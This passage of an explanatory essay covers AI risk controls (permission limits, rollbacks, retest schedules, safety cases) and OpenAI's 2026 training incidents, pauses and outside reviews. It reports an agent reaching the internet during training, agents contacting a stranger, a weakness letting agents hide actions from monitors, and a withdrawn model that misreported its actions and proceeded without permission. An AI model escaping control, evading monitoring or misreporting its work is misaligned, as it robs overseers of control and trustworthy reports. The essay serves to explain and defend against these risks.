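Limiting permissions reduces the damage from a failure whatever caused it. If the assistant needs the database for two hours a week, it can have access for only those two hours instead of all 168. An accident at a random moment would be 84 times less likely to happen while the assistant has access, although the limit would barely hinder an agent that is waiting for an opportunity. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI reduced its standing privileges (permissions that a program holds all the time) after the Hugging Face attack. This precaution depends on the software enforcing the limits correctly and on the firm knowing what each permission allows. AISI gave its agents internet access so that they could download tools, but the same permission let them contact a stranger.

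A staged release gives a new model to a few users first. Suppose a supplier receives a million requests a day and the new model handles 1% of them. If the model fails once in 10,000 requests, the supplier has a 63% chance of seeing a failure on the first day. For a one-in-a-million failure, reaching the same chance would take 100 days, and by then the supplier may be about to release its next model. Staging also relies on the early users resembling the later ones and on the early stages being safe. OpenAI reviews a model's safety before moving it from research to employee use, and again before releasing it to the public, but the attack on Hugging Face happened during research.

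A firm that fixes its model version keeps using that version until it has tested the next one. If the new version causes trouble, the firm can return to the old one, which engineers call a rollback, provided that the supplier still offers it and it works with everything that has changed since. For example, if the firm has renamed a database column, an assistant whose instructions use the old name may fail. The firm should therefore practise a rollback before it needs one. Even a fixed model can behave differently when the supplier changes its servers, as Anthropic's customers found. Attackers will also keep getting better models while the firm keeps its own version fixed.

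A rollback replaces the model but doesn't undo what the model has done. This is a particular problem for developers, who use models to write training data for other models and to grade those models' answers. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report, says OpenAI wants developers to be able to trace all such uses of a misaligned model, so that they can remove its influence if necessary.

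Adding layers of defence helps much less if the layers tend to fail together. If three layers each miss 5% of attacks independently, only one attack in 8,000 gets past all three. But if a single fault disables all three 1% of the time, about one attack in 100 gets through, which is 80 times as many. A simple program that rejects an AI assistant's forbidden actions is less likely than a second language model to share the assistant's failures.

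### How often to retest

The firm should repeat its tests whenever the model, its tools or the infrastructure changes. But it may not hear about every change, so it also needs a regular schedule. A threshold that triggers some precaution then has to leave room for growth between tests. If a measured ability doubles every d months, then in t months it grows by a factor of

2^(t/d).

With a doubling time of four months, the time horizon grows by a factor of 2^(3/4), or about 1.7, in three months and 2^(6/4), or about 2.8, in six. Suppose the firm believes its defences are adequate against an assistant with a time horizon of up to eight hours. It then has to act when the measured horizon reaches about 4.8 hours if it tests every three months, or about 2.8 hours if it tests every six.

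Those margins are minimums, because the interval also has to include the time it takes to analyse the results and strengthen the defences. If this takes a month, a firm that tests every three months needs a margin for four months, and has to act when the measured horizon reaches four hours. The firm also needs to allow for measurement error. If the true horizon could be 1.5 times the measured one, the threshold falls to about 2.7 hours.

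The assumed doubling time matters even more. With the recent 89-day doubling time from METR's data, a firm that tests every six months would need a margin of about 4 instead of 2.8. No such margin protects against an ability that appears suddenly, or a change in what the assistant tends to do rather than what it can do.

Some existing rules set a maximum interval between reviews. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI has committed, under European Union rules, to consider at least every six months whether to update its safety reports on its most capable models. OpenAI must also revise a report if further training changes a model's capabilities or if a new integration increases the risk. These conditions matter because an ability that doubles every four months could nearly triple between two scheduled reviews.

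### Safety cases and their expiry dates

A safety case brings all of this reasoning together in a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) reports that Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965. Aerospace companies and carmakers, among others, now also use them.

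The firm's case might begin with the claim that the assistant will not cause lasting damage to the billing database. The argument is that the assistant can reach only a copy, that it can't get past this restriction, that a monitor would notice if it did, and that staff could then restore the real database. Each step needs evidence, and the evidence can go out of date:

| Step in the argument | Evidence | What makes it out of date |
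|---|---|---|
| The assistant can reach only a copy | An engineer checked the network settings in July | A change to the network, the operating system or the assistant's tools |
| It can't get past the restriction | The July model failed in 300 attempts | A more capable model |
| A monitor would notice | The monitor caught 95 of 100 staged attempts | A change to the model, the monitor or the logs |
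| Staff could restore the database | They did so in 40 minutes in a drill | A change to the database or the backup system |

If the supplier releases a new model in August and a colleague replaces the router, only the last piece of evidence is still valid, even though the wording of the claim and the argument has not changed since July. A useful safety case therefore has to list the conditions that would invalidate each piece of evidence, and somebody has to check for them.

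On 20 September 2026, an agent reached the internet during an OpenAI training run. The company's safety case for the run had assumed that the model could not access the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded, according to a statement reproduced in NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*. The first assumption was wrong because of a configuration error. Monitoring raised an alert, but the automatic shutdown failed, and staff stopped the run by hand two and a half hours later. In August, OpenAI had told staff to pause a run if they couldn't determine within 30 minutes whether an alert was a false alarm.

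The case therefore didn't prevent the failure, but writing down the assumptions made it clear which one had failed and which other runs relied on it.

### OpenAI's proposal and its critics

On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and an automatic procedure strengthens the behaviour that scores well. Ideally, the documentation would amount to a safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". The company admits that such cases will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each level of capability brings new complexity.

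The guidelines combine anticipation and resilience. To prevent misbehaviour, developers would review training data, penalise models that exploit flaws in their tests, and have strong models attack the sandboxes to find gaps. To limit the damage when prevention fails, an unanswered high-priority alert would pause the run automatically. IT之家 reports that several senior managers would review each case and that any of them could veto the run. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* adds that developers would keep tamper-proof records of agents' actions, so that investigators can trust the records.

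Safety engineers had already criticised earlier attempts to apply safety cases to AI. Feakins and colleagues accept the aim but think that most of this work uses the term without following the method. In established industries, a safety case covers a system from the start of development until retirement. The AI versions mostly consist of an argument that a finished model is safe to release because tests have found no serious problem. Feakins and colleagues point out that an aircraft engine is safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions to reduce risk throughout its development, not merely because the test planes didn't crash.

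They also object to safety cases that leave out the argument. One published example cites evidence for the claim that an AI system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack, but gives no argument connecting the two. In the firm's case, the 300 failed attempts to get past the network restriction show only that the July model failed under test conditions. To conclude that the restriction will hold in use, the firm also has to argue that the model was really trying and that real conditions are no easier. A reviewer can challenge that argument only if it is written down. Feakins and colleagues warn that without written arguments, a safety case can turn into "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise for approving whatever the developer had already decided to do.

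This criticism is aimed at earlier work, including AISI's. OpenAI's guidelines partly address it by requiring developers to justify decisions during training, but they cover only reinforcement learning, not use by employees or the public. Feakins and colleagues object to dividing a case this way because the stages affect each other. For example, a flaw in the training data may do no harm until customers give the model access to their files.

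It is less clear how much of the established method can carry over. Developers can record why they chose their training data and what could go wrong, as Feakins and colleagues recommend. But an aircraft engine maker has a specification for each part and can measure how often the part fails to meet it. A general-purpose model has no such parts, so even a developer who followed the method faithfully would have weaker evidence to work with.

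In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says he thinks OpenAI's guidelines would be a great improvement if the company fully implemented them, but would not be enough for a sufficiently advanced system. He worries about relying on lists of known risks. He also wants an attempt to break the rules to count as an incident even if the defences stop it. This would give developers more data, since blocked attempts should be more common than successful ones.

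### Pauses and a withheld model

Developers had few detailed plans for the incidents of 2026, so they often responded by stopping work. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever the models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then restored a more restricted way to run code and assessed each type of work before letting it resume.

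In August, the company announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer while it gathered evidence from smaller ones. It also extended its monitoring, which adds an estimated 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers, according to Help Net Security.

After the incident on 20 September, OpenAI stopped the affected run and then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI used the pause to strengthen its defences and then had teams of AI agents try to break out of them. The agents found previously unknown flaws, including one in a widely used data compression program. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October.

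In a separate case, OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October after internal tests. OpenAI's head of safety systems told the Wall Street Journal, in an interview that thezvi quotes, that the model was worse than GPT-6 Astra in two ways. It was less honest about which actions it had taken, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

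This shows that a new model can behave worse than the last. Testing worked in this case, because it revealed the problem before any customer had the model. OpenAI hopes to train the same underlying model further and use it in later versions.

Besides halting its cybersecurity tests in July, Anthropic paused higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026). InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report that draws on TechCrunch, adds that Anthropic delayed the initial training of new frontier models by six weeks. Anthropic said the delay was unrelated to any safety incidents, so it isn't clear evidence that the company was responding to a failed forecast.

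These pauses slowed progress. If a company's abilities double every four months and a pause stops all progress, an 11-day pause leaves it about 6% behind where it would have been, and a six-week pause about 21% behind. The actual setbacks were probably smaller because other work continued. A company that expects its competitors to carry on still has a reason to keep its pauses short.

### Promises to pause

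Some companies have said in advance when they will stop. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines two thresholds for dangerous capabilities. If a model reaches the lower one, "High", the company must sufficiently reduce the risk before releasing it. If a model reaches "Critical", the company must sufficiently reduce the risk during development, even if it does not plan to release the model. OpenAI's leaders decide whether to accept their safety advisers' recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees them.

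In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026), Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, repeated on the company's behalf that it would slow or stop work on systems it can't sufficiently safeguard. Lehane also called for shared standards on when everybody should stop.

In February 2026, Anthropic weakened a similar promise to pause development if it didn't have adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the new policy no longer requires a pause if Anthropic lacks a significant lead over a competitor. The argument for the change is that a careful company that stops alone may let a less careful one get ahead. The argument against it is that the promise no longer applies when the race is close, which is when companies are most tempted to neglect safety.

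Companies can more easily keep promises that depend on what their competitors do if outsiders can check who is keeping them. In a pilot review published in October, METR and Redwood Research found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

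In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo Research, to examine its models during training and internal use. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that their access falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September. Apollo's team of six will work inside the company for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may remove confidential information from these reports, but not findings just because they are unfavourable.

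IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI also described a new "Control Room" that can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of a command. This time isn't directly comparable with the two and a half hours in September, because that delay started at the alert, not at a command. The control is built into the systems that run the models, so research projects don't need their own ways to stop a model.

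By 1 December, OpenAI had proposed that the industry limit how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. InfoCom reports that companies would have to show that they had adequate safeguards each time a model was about to cross a set threshold, and that they could raise the limits as safety techniques improved. OpenAI left open who would enforce the limits.

OpenAI wants to base the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Perplexity equals e^L, where L is the model's average loss per token, measured with natural logarithms. Developers can forecast the loss from a scaling law, so they could estimate before a training run whether the model would cross a threshold. But perplexity is an average that doesn't show which abilities a model has. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledges that it misses the gains from step-by-step reasoning and is hard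 to compare between companies. OpenAI has published figures for its own models, but outsiders can't verify them because they come from the company's internal code.
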